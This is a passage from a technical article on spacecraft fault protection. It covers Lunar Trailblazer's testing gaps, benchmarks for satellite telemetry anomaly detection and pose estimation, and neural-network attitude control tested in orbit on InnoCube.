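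The craft could have used the same warning. One possible requirement is "If the arrays produce less than a tenth of their expected current for ten minutes while the Sun sensors detect sunlight, the software shall turn the arrays slowly until the current peaks." This would point the arrays at the Sun even if the axis were defined with the wrong sign, because it relies on the measured current rather than the axis definition. It would need its own protections, since a broken current sensor could set the arrays turning for no reason.

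### Two corrections that went no further

Shortly before shipment, Lunar Trailblazer's software had two errors that people on the project had already found, or nearly found.

The power expert had corrected the overvoltage limit while helping to design an extra circuit card late in testing. The expert documented the new value, but it never reached the final fault protection documents or the software. The project later reviewed the craft's settings, an obvious chance to notice the difference. NASA's board describes that review as more of an education session for the operators than a check of the values against what the team had learned in testing.

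This resembles the missing clause on Mars Polar Lander, except that here a single number was lost. A number is easier to protect because a program can compare it with another. The project could have kept one approved list of limits, with the evidence for each, and a rule such as "No change to a limit shall be closed until the value read back from the spacecraft matches the approved list." A trained fault detector would need the same control, since someone also has to choose how unusual a reading must be to trigger an alarm.

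The note about the arrays is less clear-cut. In a test of the gimbals, a positive command turned each one clockwise, as the specification required. Somebody then flagged that the arrays turned "opposite" to each other. That was not necessarily a fault, because two arrays on opposite sides of a craft turn in opposite directions relative to it if each turns clockwise as seen from its own side. The project closed the flag with a note that the flight software's commands allowed for the difference.

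The gimbal test had not checked the note's claim about the software. The engineers had measured which way the arrays turned, but the people who calculated the flight commands used the opposite direction. An engineer could have resolved the flag properly with only arithmetic, by taking a command from the final sequence, applying the measured direction of rotation, and checking which way the array would face.

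### Pointing the arrays before launch

An end-to-end pointing test was the direct way to find the error. With the final software loaded, the team would give the spacecraft the Sun's position, let safe mode command the arrays, and check which way they faced. The test does not need real sunlight. *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing* (White, 2008) includes a sample assessment that rates "find Sun" as an event for which engineers can reproduce the configuration, timeline and starting conditions on the ground, but not the environment.

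Whether a test catches the error depends on the angle chosen. If the array already faces the right way, θ and the error 2θ are both zero, and the faulty software passes. A required turn of 180 degrees also hides the error, because the array ends up in the same place whichever way it turns. A required turn of 90 degrees makes the error obvious, because the array ends up 180 degrees from where it should be.

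Lockheed Martin never ran a complete pointing test. The final launch trajectory arrived late and would have prevented the star tracker, a camera that finds the craft's orientation from the stars, from working as planned. Engineers therefore loaded a new safe mode configuration just before shipping the craft. They ran a shortened launch test, but the craft was already attached to other hardware and could not move its solar arrays.

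### Injecting faults and combining sequences

A pointing test would not have revealed how the fault responses interacted. Engineers need fault injection to see that, which on this spacecraft would have meant creating false alarms, cutting power and forcing reboots at awkward moments. The last column shows what the board's account of the flight implies.

| Injected fault | Correct result | Lunar Trailblazer |
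|---|---|---|
| Highest normal voltage at the overvoltage sensor | No alarm | Alarm and fault response |
| Overvoltage alarm while safe mode is moving the arrays | One sequence stops, the other takes over | Both continue, computer reboots |
| Power reset during radio contact | Radio returns ready for commands | Radio can return misconfigured |
| Reboot after operators correct the arrays | Arrays return to the corrected direction | Arrays turn away from the Sun again |

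The first test uses a healthy input, which is the only way to expose a false alarm. The faulty limit would have passed the usual test, in which a tester raises the voltage until the alarm goes off, because an alarm that is too sensitive always responds to a real danger.

Limited time and money restricted the fault protection tests to some of the demanding cases. Problems with the ground equipment also hindered tests of the whole system. Suitable test equipment does not have to be elaborate. Stottler Henke, a software company, describes a small-satellite test bed at Montana State University to which its partners added boards so that a fault in one subsystem would cause problems in others.

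NASA's board found that Lockheed Martin had not examined what happened when sequences ran at the same time. The naive approach, checking every pair, is a lot of work because n sequences form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or twice as many if it matters which one starts first.

| Sequences | Pairs | Pairs in either order | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 1,140 |
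| 40 | 780 | 1,560 | 9,880 |

Doubling the number of sequences roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The delay between the two starts matters too. If engineers tested each ordered pair with ten different delays, and each run took ten minutes, twenty sequences would need 3,800 runs, or more than 26 days of continuous testing.

But most pairs have little to do with each other. If only four of the twenty sequences command the solar arrays, they form 12 ordered pairs, and 120 runs would take 20 hours. The collision that rebooted Lunar Trailblazer's computer involved a pair of this kind. The engineers would also have to consider indirect effects. The overvoltage response disabled the radio by resetting the power unit, without sending the radio a command. The list for each sequence should therefore include everything the sequence can switch off.

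Testing pairs would still not have covered the whole failure, which involved the arrays, the resets, the battery and the radio over many hours. Engineers can also run a few long simulations of the first day in space, injecting several faults in each and letting the simulated battery run down. If the operators take part, the simulations would also show whether they have enough information and staff. Lunar Trailblazer's team had planned four rehearsals, but the board judged them not detailed enough to prepare people for faults that set off other faults.

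### Test like you fly

Omitting the pointing test broke a rule engineers call "test like you fly", which means testing the craft in the way it will operate, with the same hardware, software, sequence of events and timing. *Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems* (White and Tilney, 2016), from The Aerospace Corporation, says that the method grew out of investigations into failed missions. It describes checking requirements as necessary but insufficient, and warns that tests run without the last software version before flight will miss faults that appear only under mission conditions.

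No ground test can match a flight completely. Gill, Gurecki and colleagues, in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*, describe how NASA intends to handle the differences in Artemis, its programme of crewed lunar missions. For each planned test, engineers write an exception for every way the test differs from the flight. They then assess how the difference could affect the crew and the mission, look for better ways to test, and record the remaining risk. The Aerospace Corporation's *Design Assurance* says that a project should also keep the evidence for any judgement that a critical exception is harmless.

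Lunar Trailblazer's array test was on the project's "incompressible" list of tests that a project must do however late it is. The tests that Lockheed Martin did run used neither the final flight software nor the final operating commands. The project missed this exception, and NASA's board reports that the missing test never appeared on a risk list. If someone had written "array direction not tested with final software", managers would at least have had to decide whether to launch anyway.

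A space shuttle repair described by Gill and colleagues shows why a late change calls for a new test. Technicians had plugged damaged oxygen tubes in an engine with pins. They treated this as a standard repair that did not require another test firing. On flight STS-93, a pin came out and damaged the engine's nozzle. Of 19 pins that had come out in ground tests, 18 had done so in the first firing, so one more firing might well have exposed the loose pin. Boeing's 2019 Starliner flight, covered in a later section, also suffered from incomplete end-to-end testing.

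Lockheed Martin almost certainly knew the rule. The Aerospace Corporation's *Test Like You Fly* (2010) came out of a 2008 workshop for government and industry, held at a Lockheed Martin site in Denver. White and Tilney caution against leaving the method to the test department alone, because it also depends on people who understand the mission. On Lunar Trailblazer, the software team lacked a leader for a long time and worked apart from the rest of the project, so it was poorly placed to notice that its last changes had made an earlier test obsolete.

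### What "accepted risk" covers

NASA ranks missions by how much risk it will accept, from Class A (the least) to Class D (the most). Lunar Trailblazer was a Class D mission in SIMPLEx, a programme of low-cost planetary missions. JPL says these missions have higher risk and lighter oversight requirements to keep costs down. In its statement to NPR, Lockheed Martin said it was improving its fault management, flight software and testing, but also spoke of balancing risk on programmes with less money and management.

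A sound argument supports this policy. Suppose, for illustration, that NASA can fly two cheap missions, each with a 60 percent chance of success, for the price of one with a 95 percent chance. The two cheap missions would give 1.2 successes on average, and the expensive one 0.95. A cheap mission can also try technology that would be too risky for a flagship.

Scott Hubbard, a former director of NASA's Ames Research Center, told NPR that Class D was supposed to mean a risk of less precise science, not of the whole mission failing. He favours taking risks that are understood and reduced, and says that "cheap failure is no good for anybody". The Space Review puts Lunar Trailblazer's revised cost at $72 million, 30 percent above the original cap, because of overruns at Lockheed Martin and a change of launch. Moon Monday's *NASA falters in communications yet again with Lunar Trailblazer failure*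 notes that the mission had passed a review that could have led to its cancellation, and criticises NASA for not publishing the board's findings itself.

The critics have the better case on the arrays. Managers at Lockheed Martin knowingly accepted 11 unresolved risks before launch, and the Class D policy can reasonably justify such decisions. But the untested array direction was not on any risk list. Nobody had decided to accept that risk, so the policy cannot justify launching with it. NASA's board makes the same general point, that people must understand a risk before they can accept it, and that if finding out is too expensive, everyone involved should know the risk is unmeasured.

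The omission had causes besides money. Lockheed Martin finished assembly and testing with reserves left, then paused for about six weeks before launch to hold down its labour costs. Even if success was worth only the mission's $72 million cost, a $1 million test would have been worth buying if it raised the chance of success by 1.4 percentage points. But the company was short of experienced people, and the launch date was a constant worry. The switch to Athena's rocket had moved the planned launch from late 2024 to late 2023, and the team made decisions to suit that date, such as keeping the troublesome power unit. The launch then slipped by more than a year, which would have left time for many of the missing tests, but nobody could have counted on the delay.

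NASA applied some of the lessons soon afterwards. It gave extra scrutiny to Escapade, a pair of low-cost Mars probes, before their launch in November 2025, according to NPR.

### Designing fault protection from a model

Late fault protection is a problem beyond Lunar Trailblazer. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions*, an article from August 2026, says that engineers often add fault management as a "bandage fix" after they have designed the system for normal operation. It describes a method by Qualtech Systems, a NASA contractor, for developing fault management from the same model as the rest of the design.

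The company tried this on early plans for HelioSwarm, a mission of nine satellites that will study the solar wind. Its engineers described the satellites' subsystems and main requirements in SysML, a standard language for modelling complex systems. Their software translated this description into a model of how components can fail and how the effects spread, then used the model to generate fault trees and a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. The software can also simulate a component failure to test whether the planned response would contain it, and recommend where to put sensors.

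Such a model of a craft like Lunar Trailblazer might have shown early that the response to an overvoltage could cause a power reset, which would turn off the radio. Engineers could then have asked what state the radio would be in after the reset. They could have found the conflict between the two array sequences only if they had modeled the sequences in enough detail.

The method would not automatically have corrected the two known errors. If the model contained the old voltage limit or the reversed axis, its analyses would repeat the mistake in every document. The advantage would be that engineers could correct it in one place, provided that the flight software took its values from the model and somebody compared the model with the real arrays. NASA presents the HelioSwarm work as a successful demonstration, but the article does not report how many faults the method found that engineers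 working by hand had missed.

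## Learned detectors: benchmarks on satellite telemetry and camera images

Lunar Trailblazer's false overvoltage alarms came from a fixed limit that was too low. Satellite operators still rely mostly on fixed limits, and engineers look for subtler faults by hand. A trained network might detect faults that no single limit would catch, but it can also raise false alarms. Researchers have built public benchmarks to measure both detection and false alarms. One uses years of telemetry from ESA satellites, and another uses pictures of a satellite as it would appear from an approaching spacecraft.

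### How a prediction error becomes an alarm

Suppose a battery is usually at 20 °C in sunlight and 5 °C in the Earth's shadow. A reading of 20 °C in shadow suggests a fault, but an alarm set at 40 °C will not go off. A detector based on prediction can catch the fault because it compares each reading with the value it predicted from earlier readings.

NASA engineers developed Telemanom, a widely used detector of this kind. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, describe how it works:

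1. A neural network takes the last 250 readings from one or more channels. (A channel is a single stream of data, such as one temperature.)
2. It predicts the next ten readings.
3. The software takes the absolute difference between each prediction and the actual reading, and smooths these errors over time.
4. It flags the periods in which the smoothed error exceeds a threshold, which it recalculates as the data change.

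The network trains on fault-free data, so it needs no examples of faults. However, it cannot predict events that depend on decisions made on Earth. If operators command a manoeuvre, the readings and its prediction error both jump, although nothing is wrong.

### ESA's benchmark

Kotowski and colleagues built their benchmark with engineers who operate ESA's satellites. It covers two anonymous missions. The researchers left out a third mission because its few anomalies were too easy to find and its data had too many gaps.

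| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 76 | 100 |
| Channels monitored for anomalies | 58 | 47 |
| Readings | 775 million | 777 million |
| Anomalies | 118 | 31 |
| Rare nominal events | 78 | 613 |
| Share of readings inside labelled events | 1.80% | 0.58% |

A rare nominal event is unusual but expected, such as a planned manoeuvre or a reset that operators commanded. An unexpected reset is an anomaly, even if it looks the same in the data as a commanded one. In Mission 1, 83 of the 196 anomalies and rare events stayed within the normal range on every channel, so simple upper and lower limits could not have caught them.

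The operators' anomaly reports gave only approximate times and listed only a few of the affected channels, so the team labelling the data searched the whole record again, partly with detection algorithms, and found events the operators had overlooked. Each detector trains on the first half of a mission and is scored on the second half, as if engineers had introduced it midway through the flight.

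### Precision, recall and the event score

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that match real events, and recall is the share of real events that the detector catches. If there are ten real events and a detector raises 12 alarms, eight of which each match a different one, its precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and its recall is 8/10, or 0.8.

The benchmark's main score counts whole events. An event counts as caught if the detector flags any part of it. On its own, this rule has an absurd consequence: a detector that flags every moment of the mission catches every event and has no separate false alarms, so its precision is perfect. The benchmark therefore multiplies precision by the share of healthy time that the detector leaves unflagged, which is zero for such a detector. It then combines this corrected precision P with recall R:

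F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight than recall. If the false alarms in the example cover a tenth of the healthy time, P is 0.6 and the score is 0.63.

The preference for precision came from the operators. *The Making of the European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection* (Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues, 2025) reports that every operations engineer complained about false alarms from existing systems. The engineers cared less about marking the exact extent of an event, because an alarm that overlaps any part of it is enough to start an investigation. They also disliked early alarms, because an engineer who checks an alarm before anything is visible in the data finds nothing and may dismiss it.

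### The older NASA dataset

Many earlier studies used a dataset that NASA released in 2018 with Telemanom. It contains 82 short recordings, 27 from the Curiosity rover and 55 from SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture. Each recording has only one telemetry channel, and the recordings are not synchronised, so they cannot show how a fault spreads between parts of a spacecraft. ESA's benchmark has about 2,200 times as many readings.

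Kotowski and colleagues note that recent papers widely criticise the NASA data. They discuss four flaws that Wu and Keogh found in popular anomaly datasets: anomalies that are trivial to find, too many anomalies, wrong labels, and anomalies bunched near the end of a recording. Labelled events cover almost 9 percent of the NASA readings, several times the share in data from ESA's missions.

The scoring was often too generous as well. Under a common method called point adjustment, a detector that flags a single reading in an event gets credit for every reading in it. The NASA dataset's own figures show how misleading this can be. Its 105 events average about 600 readings each. A program that flags 1 percent of readings at random has this chance of hitting an event of average length:

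1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

About 900 of 10,000 readings belong to events, and the program is credited with detecting nearly all of them. It also flags about 91 of the 9,100 healthy readings, so its precision is about 0.91 and its recall almost 1, even though it doesn't use the data. Any high score that relies on point adjustment needs to be compared with the score from random guessing.

### What the ESA results show

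Kotowski and colleagues tested eight types of detector, mostly with standard settings, on all the channels and on a small group of channels from each mission. For each test, the table gives the detector with the highest F0.5 score for all events. The last column gives that detector's score for anomalies alone.

| Test | Best detector | Precision | Recall | F0.5, all events | F0.5, anomalies only |
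|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | Telemanom, adjusted | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 | 0.968 |
| Mission 1, all channels | Telemanom, adjusted | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 | 0.039 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Windowed isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.000 |
| Mission 2, all channels | Five-standard-deviation rule | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 | 0.001 |

The adjusted Telemanom in the first row, which ignores small errors, missed more than half of all events but caught 86 percent of the anomalies. Most of the events it missed were rare nominal ones, which operators would rather not be alerted to, so the result is better than it looks. However, the researchers chose the error cut-off by hand and warn that it may not suit other missions.

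With all the channels, its precision fell from 0.999 to 0.050. More channels mean more chances for a false alarm, and because the channels are closely connected, an error in one prediction often spreads to others.

In the smaller Mission 2 test, the isolation forest, which looks for readings that are easy to separate from the rest, scored 0.949 by finding manoeuvres and other planned events, but it caught none of the actual anomalies. The test had only four anomalies, so this is weak evidence about the method, though it is a good reason to report anomalies separately from planned events. On the full set of channels, the best performer was a rule with no neural network, which flags any reading more than five standard deviations from its channel's average.

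The benchmark's creators launched a public competition on the data science site Kaggle in 2025, using Mission 1 and the same main score. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) describes an entry that, unlike Telemanom, learned from labelled anomalies. It extracted short characteristic shapes from them and measured how closely new data matched. Separate models checked each channel, and further models combined their results. To avoid overfitting, the researchers trained each layer on data that the layers below had not seen.

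The paper describes its results as "top-tier", but the competition also rewarded detectors for flagging rare nominal events, so even a winning score would not show that a detector can tell a fault from a manoeuvre. The system was also designed specifically for Mission 1. A library of past anomalies should help with recurring faults, but less with new ones.

### A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent

A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent sounds low. But suppose a spacecraft has 1,000 channels and each produces a reading every 30 seconds, roughly the main sampling rate in Mission 1. That makes 2,880 readings a day per channel:

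1,000 × 2,880 × 0.001 = 2,880 false alarms a day

If an engineer needs ten minutes to check each false flag, the work takes 480 hours a day, or 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If the flags come in runs of ten and the software merges each run into one alarm, the remaining 288 alarms still take 48 hours to check. Even Mission 1's 58 monitored channels would produce 167 false flags a day.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. The next table assumes that prediction errors on healthy data follow a normal distribution and that a fault shifts the error of a single reading by four standard deviations.

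| Threshold, in standard deviations | False alarms a day, 1,000 channels | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7,800 | 16% |
| 3.3 | 2,800 | 24% |
| 4 | 180 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 84% |

No row in this table is good enough. A better option is to raise an alarm only after two flagged readings in a row. With a threshold of three standard deviations, this gives about 21 false alarms a day if the errors are independent, and a fault that lasts ten minutes will almost certainly trigger an alarm. However, it delays detection by at least 30 seconds and misses any fault that affects only one reading. Twelve of Mission 1's labelled events lasted no more than three readings.

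Real errors are neither normally distributed nor independent, so engineers should set thresholds from data. ESA lists a 2026 talk on using conformal prediction for this kind of detector. In the simplest form of conformal prediction, engineers take 999 healthy readings that the network did not train on and set the threshold at the network's largest error on them. A new healthy reading is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the shape of the distribution. This works only if the new reading is taken under the same conditions as the others. A threshold set in summer may fail when the satellite's orbit starts taking it through the Earth's shadow.

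The proportion of false alarms matters as well as the number. On all of Mission 1's channels, the adjusted Telemanom caught about 80 events at a precision of 0.05, which implies roughly 1,500 false alarms in 84 months, or about one every two days. The true rate is probably higher, because ESA stretched the timeline by an undisclosed factor to keep the mission anonymous. An engineer could easily check that many alarms, but might stop looking carefully after a few months because 19 out of 20 would be false.

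Some tests measure false alarms poorly because they contain few healthy cases. *Product Assurance for AI-based Telemetry Health Monitoring of Safety-Critical Space Robotics* (Gasperski, Diemert and colleagues, 2025) reports early results for detectors meant to help people on the ground monitor space robots. In 3,970 test cases, the detectors caught 96.7 percent of the anomalies but recognised only 50 percent of the healthy cases. The totals imply that only about ten cases were healthy, so the 50 percent figure could be far too high or far too low.

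### Finding a satellite's position and attitude in a picture

A spacecraft that approaches a satellite to inspect, repair or remove it has to know the satellite's pose, meaning its position and attitude relative to the spacecraft's camera.

Some networks estimate the pose directly from the picture. Others first find known points on the satellite, such as the corners of its body. A conventional program then searches for the pose that would make those points appear where the network found them. It relies on the geometry of a camera:

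size in the picture = focal length × real size / distance

A panel 1 metre wide appears 300 pixels wide from 10 metres away, if the camera has a focal length of 3,000 pixels. If the network places the panel's edges 3 pixels too far apart, the calculated distance is 9.9 metres, an error of 10 centimetres. The pattern of points also gives the attitude, because a panel looks narrower when it turns away from the camera.

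Training a network takes thousands of pictures with known poses. Few such pictures exist from orbit, so researchers render them on a computer. The network may then learn details of the rendering, such as unnaturally clean shadows, that real pictures lack. Researchers call the loss of accuracy on real pictures the domain gap.

### From synthetic pictures to the laboratory

*Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019) describes an early competition with 48 teams. The best method published before the competition had average errors of 8.43 degrees and 0.783 metres. Most teams did worse on real images than on synthetic ones. Three did better, perhaps because the real images showed a narrower range of poses. The team that won on synthetic images was not the most accurate on real ones, so a mission that chose its network by synthetic score could have picked one that was less accurate on real images.

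ESA and Stanford University built their next competition around this gap. Its dataset, SPEED+, contains 59,960 synthetic images of a satellite called Tango. *How Important are Data Augmentations to Close the Domain Gap* (2024) reports that the test set has 9,531 photographs of a mock-up in a laboratory. Some show it under lightboxes that imitate the soft light reflected from the Earth. In the others, an arc lamp imitates direct sunlight, according to *Bridging the Domain Gap in Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022). That paper uses error thresholds of 0.169 degrees and about 2 millimetres per metre of distance, based on the calibration of the laboratory. Differences between networks that are smaller than these thresholds may be due more to the laboratory than to the networks.

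The competition ran from October 2021 to March 2022. Teams had the correct poses only for the synthetic images, but they could also train on unlabelled laboratory images (*Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, 2024). This made the test easier than a first flight, because a team could adapt its network to the look of the laboratory. *FastPose-ViT* (2025) reports that some leading teams tuned their training images using prior knowledge of the hidden test conditions, and that the organisers later criticised this. A low error on SPEED+ may therefore reflect familiarity with its two lighting set-ups.

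*FastPose-ViT* also shows how much of the gap remained in 2025. The network estimates the pose directly and runs in real time on small computers. It matches the best methods that search for known points when the training and test images come from the same source, but on the SPEED+ laboratory images it falls behind methods that combine a network with conventional geometry. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the network was trained using only the released data and generic changes to the training images, but a mission to an unfamiliar target would face similar restrictions.

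SPEED+ also shows only one satellite, so a good score does not show how well a network would handle other targets. Moshontz and Qi report a similar limitation in *Meet the winners of the Pose Bowl challenge*: the algorithm on Seeker, a low-cost NASA craft for inspecting other spacecraft, had been trained on just one type of spacecraft. They add that inspection craft typically have limited computing resources, which restricts the networks they can run.

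A network could also keep learning in flight. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* reports that such training can fully close the gap in attitude estimates, even for a network that was poorly trained at first. It also notes that a gap remains between laboratory and flight images. If the training relies on the craft's own pose estimate, a wrong estimate could train the network to repeat the error. HAKUTO-R's altitude filter had a related weakness.

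### Unfamiliar pictures and confident errors

A pose network outputs a pose for any picture, including one of the Moon or a lens flare. Many networks also report a confidence, but this comes from the same network and can be high even for a picture unlike any in training. Out-of-distribution detectors are meant to flag such pictures before the spacecraft acts on the pose.

One method uses the numbers inside the network. Before it produces an answer, the network turns each picture into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called features. Engineers record the average features μ of the training pictures and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together. For a new picture with features z, the software calculates:

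d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The method rejects a picture if d² is too large. This test has the same form as the screening test in a navigation filter, but uses the training pictures in place of the filter's prediction. Another method trains several networks separately and rejects a picture if their answers disagree.

Neither method checks whether the network's answer is right. Suppose a spacecraft takes 10,000 pictures, 500 of them unfamiliar. The network gets 40 percent of the unfamiliar pictures wrong and 1 percent of the familiar ones. A detector rejects 90 percent of the unfamiliar pictures and 1 percent of the familiar ones, regardless of whether the network is right.

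| Pictures | Total | Wrong answers | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 500 | 200 | 180 | 270 |
| Familiar | 9,500 | 95 | 1 | 94 |
| All | 10,000 | 295 | 181 | 364 |

The detector flags 90 percent of unfamiliar pictures but only 61 percent of the errors, and it rejects twice as many correct answers as wrong ones. It misses nearly all the errors on familiar pictures. A box-shaped satellite with similar ends is a likely source of these errors. The network finds all the corners in an ordinary picture but reports, with high confidence, an attitude that is wrong by 180 degrees. Several networks trained on the same images may well make the same error.

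Catching that error requires other information. A satellite cannot turn 180 degrees in a tenth of a second, so software that tracks its orientation from image to image can reject a sudden flip. But if the first answer was wrong, the same check will reject the correct answers that follow. A second sensor, such as a laser scanner, would help more. Engineers can also train a monitor to predict how well a controller will perform, which the next section covers.

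### Writing a requirement for a detector

"European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry" lists nine requirements for detectors. For example, a detector must give a yes-or-no answer, and it should name the affected channels and learn not to repeat alarms for rare nominal events. According to the paper, no known algorithm meets all nine. An algorithm that did might still be useless, because the requirements set no limits on missed faults, response time or false alarms.

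A testable requirement might read: "During normal operations, including eclipses and data gaps of up to ten minutes, the detector shall flag at least 95 percent of uncommanded drops in battery voltage of more than 5 percent lasting at least two minutes. It shall do so within 90 seconds of the start of the drop or, if data are missing then, within 90 seconds of their return. It shall raise no more than one false alarm a day across all channels."

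Each part rules out an easy way to pass. Without the event class, a detector could reach 95 percent by finding manoeuvres, as the isolation forest did. Without the time limit, it could pass even if it reported the drop after the battery was empty. The false alarm budget has to cover the whole spacecraft, because even a low rate per reading can add up to many false alarms across many channels. With 1,000 channels at Mission 1's sampling rate, one false alarm a day is about one in 2.9 million readings. The operating conditions matter because a detector tested only in sunlight might treat every eclipse as a fault.

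The false-alarm limit in this requirement is much easier to test than the detection rate. If a detector averages exactly one false alarm a day, the chance of three days without any is about 5 percent, so a few days without a false alarm in each operating condition are reasonable evidence. To show 95 percent detection with the same confidence, a detector must catch 59 out of 59 independent events, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The second half of Mission 1 contains only 55 anomalies of all kinds, so engineers would have to add simulated voltage drops to real telemetry and vary their size, speed and timing.

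Engineers can also test detectors without new examples of faults. Gasperski and colleagues write rules for how a detector should respond when they alter its input. Under one rule, a detector that correctly accepts a healthy recording should still accept it after a one-second shift. Their best models failed 30 of 150 tests of this rule. The same idea works for images, where slightly brightening a picture should not change the estimated pose.

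For a camera, the requirement should allow the network to reject a picture: "At distances of 5 to 20 metres, in any lighting on the approved list, the software shall report the target's attitude or declare the picture unusable. No more than one reported attitude in 10,000 shall be wrong by more than 20 degrees." The requirement also needs a limit on how long the software may go without reporting an attitude, or a network that rejected every picture would pass. Even a perfect result on all 9,531 SPEED+ laboratory images would not be enough to show that the network meets the 1 in 10,000 limit. It would support an error rate of only about 1 in 3,200, assuming that the images were independent and resembled those taken in space.

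### Faults that are not in the data

A benchmark can score a detector only against labelled events, so if the detector finds a real fault that the labellers missed, it counts as a false alarm. ESA's team reduced this problem by searching the data repeatedly, but acknowledges that some wrong labels are inevitable.

The benchmark also lacks the worst faults. Kotowski and colleagues chose long stretches of successful operation and avoided recordings that end in failure, because a detector could score well on those simply by flagging the end. This makes the benchmark fairer, but the satellites survived nearly everything in it, so a detector's score may be a poor guide to how well it would detect a fault that ends a mission.

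Training data are scarcest when a spacecraft is new. The main ESA test provides 84 months of training data for Mission 1 and 21 for Mission 2, and the shortest training period for Mission 1 is about three months. Lunar Trailblazer lost contact within 12 hours of separating from its rocket, so a detector would have had to be trained on data from ground tests or other satellites. The ground tests had not shown what the solar arrays would do in flight.

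Engineers can still estimate how well a detector handles unfamiliar faults by leaving one class of fault out of the training data, testing on that class, and repeating this for every other class. Mission 1 has 22 classes of event, so this would be much more informative than a single overall score. Performance should drop less for detectors that learn from healthy data than for those that match the shapes of known anomalies. But both would miss a fault that changes no monitored channel. When Remote Agent deadlocked, for example, the telemetry still showed a healthy spacecraft.

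## Neural networks that steer satellites, 2025 and 2026

The networks in those benchmarks only supply information, and a person or another program decides what to do with it. In 2025, researchers began to let networks control spacecraft directly. A network from the University of Würzburg turned a satellite by commanding its wheels. Another, from The Aerospace Corporation and its partners, chose where a satellite should point its sensor while keeping it away from the Sun. Both worked in orbit. It is harder to know what such a network would do if it received wrong information.

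### How LeLaR learned to turn a satellite

The Würzburg experiment, LeLaR (from the German for "learning attitude control"), ran on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite that went into orbit in January 2025. InnoCube turns with three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite turns the other way. The satellite's standard controller calculates the torque, or turning force, from a short formula, simplified here:

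torque = −a × attitude error − b × rotation rate

The first term turns the satellite towards its target, and the second slows it down. Engineers set the constants a and b by hand.

LeLaR replaced this formula with a small neural network, which *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. Once a second, the network received 39 numbers, including the attitude error, the rotation rate, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field. Most came in pairs, one from the current second and one from the previous, so the network could detect how the satellite was responding. It returned a torque for each of the three wheels.

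The network learned which torques to apply by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in a simulator, without being shown the correct ones. The training program tried torques, scored the results, and adjusted the network to make high-scoring choices more likely. The score rose as the attitude error shrank, with a large bonus for getting within about 1 degree of the target. It fell if the satellite turned faster than 10 degrees per second or the commands changed abruptly. The last round of training covered a billion simulated seconds, or about 32 years.

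A network trained this way adapts to the simulator, which never matches the spacecraft exactly. Engineers call the difference the simulation-to-reality gap. The Würzburg team tried to bridge it by varying the simulated satellite from run to run. For example, they changed its resistance to turning by up to 15 percent on each axis and added 20 percent more sensor noise than they had measured in a vacuum chamber.

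Such variations cover only differences that someone has anticipated, and InnoCube's wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not model. A wheel could ignore commands for up to 20 seconds after switching on, or stop responding near zero speed. In one test, a wheel's measured speed jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, but the satellite's steady attitude showed that the wheel's actual speed had not changed. The team chose not to add these effects to the simulator, to see whether the network could cope with them anyway.

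### Thirteen turns in December 2025

On 30 October 2025, an early version of the network turned InnoCube to within 1 degree of its target in 114 seconds. In December, the team ran two series of turns with the final version and repeated both with the standard controller. A turn counted as successful if the error on every axis stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds.

| | Network in orbit | Network in simulation | Standard controller in orbit |
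|---|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 7 successes | 7 successes | 3 successes |
| Average time to settle | 66 s | 34 s | 71 s, successes only |
| Six varied turns | 6 successes | 6 successes | 2 successes |
| Average time to settle | 87 s | 50 s | 106 s, successes only |

The comparison favored the network, and Djebko and colleagues do not present it as a fair one. The standard controller was designed for a mission that needed pointing accuracy of only 17 degrees, while the network had trained for 1 degree. With the limit relaxed to 2 degrees, the standard controller succeeded every time. The results show that a network trained only in simulation can control a real satellite, but a carefully tuned standard controller might have done as well.

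The simulator predicted the final accuracy well, but settling took nearly twice as long in orbit as in simulation, which would matter on a mission with a deadline. Thirteen successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 20 percent, by the calculation used for Remote Agent.

Another gap in the evidence is that InnoCube has no star tracker, so the team measured each turn by adding up gyroscope readings. Before most turns, they reset the attitude estimate to a chosen value, so the satellite turned relative to whatever orientation it had at the time. This is a reasonable way to test a controller by itself, but if the gyroscopes had an uncorrected error of 0.01 degrees per second, the satellite would drift by 1 degree in 100 seconds while its data showed it exactly on target. The network would act on the wrong estimate, as Schiaparelli's software did.

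### A sensor that had to avoid the Sun

The second experiment used a satellite roughly the size of a shoebox in low Earth orbit. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that the satellite's sensor had to point within 30 degrees of the direction the mission required and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. As the satellite circled the Earth, the angle between the required direction and the Sun changed, and at times it was small.

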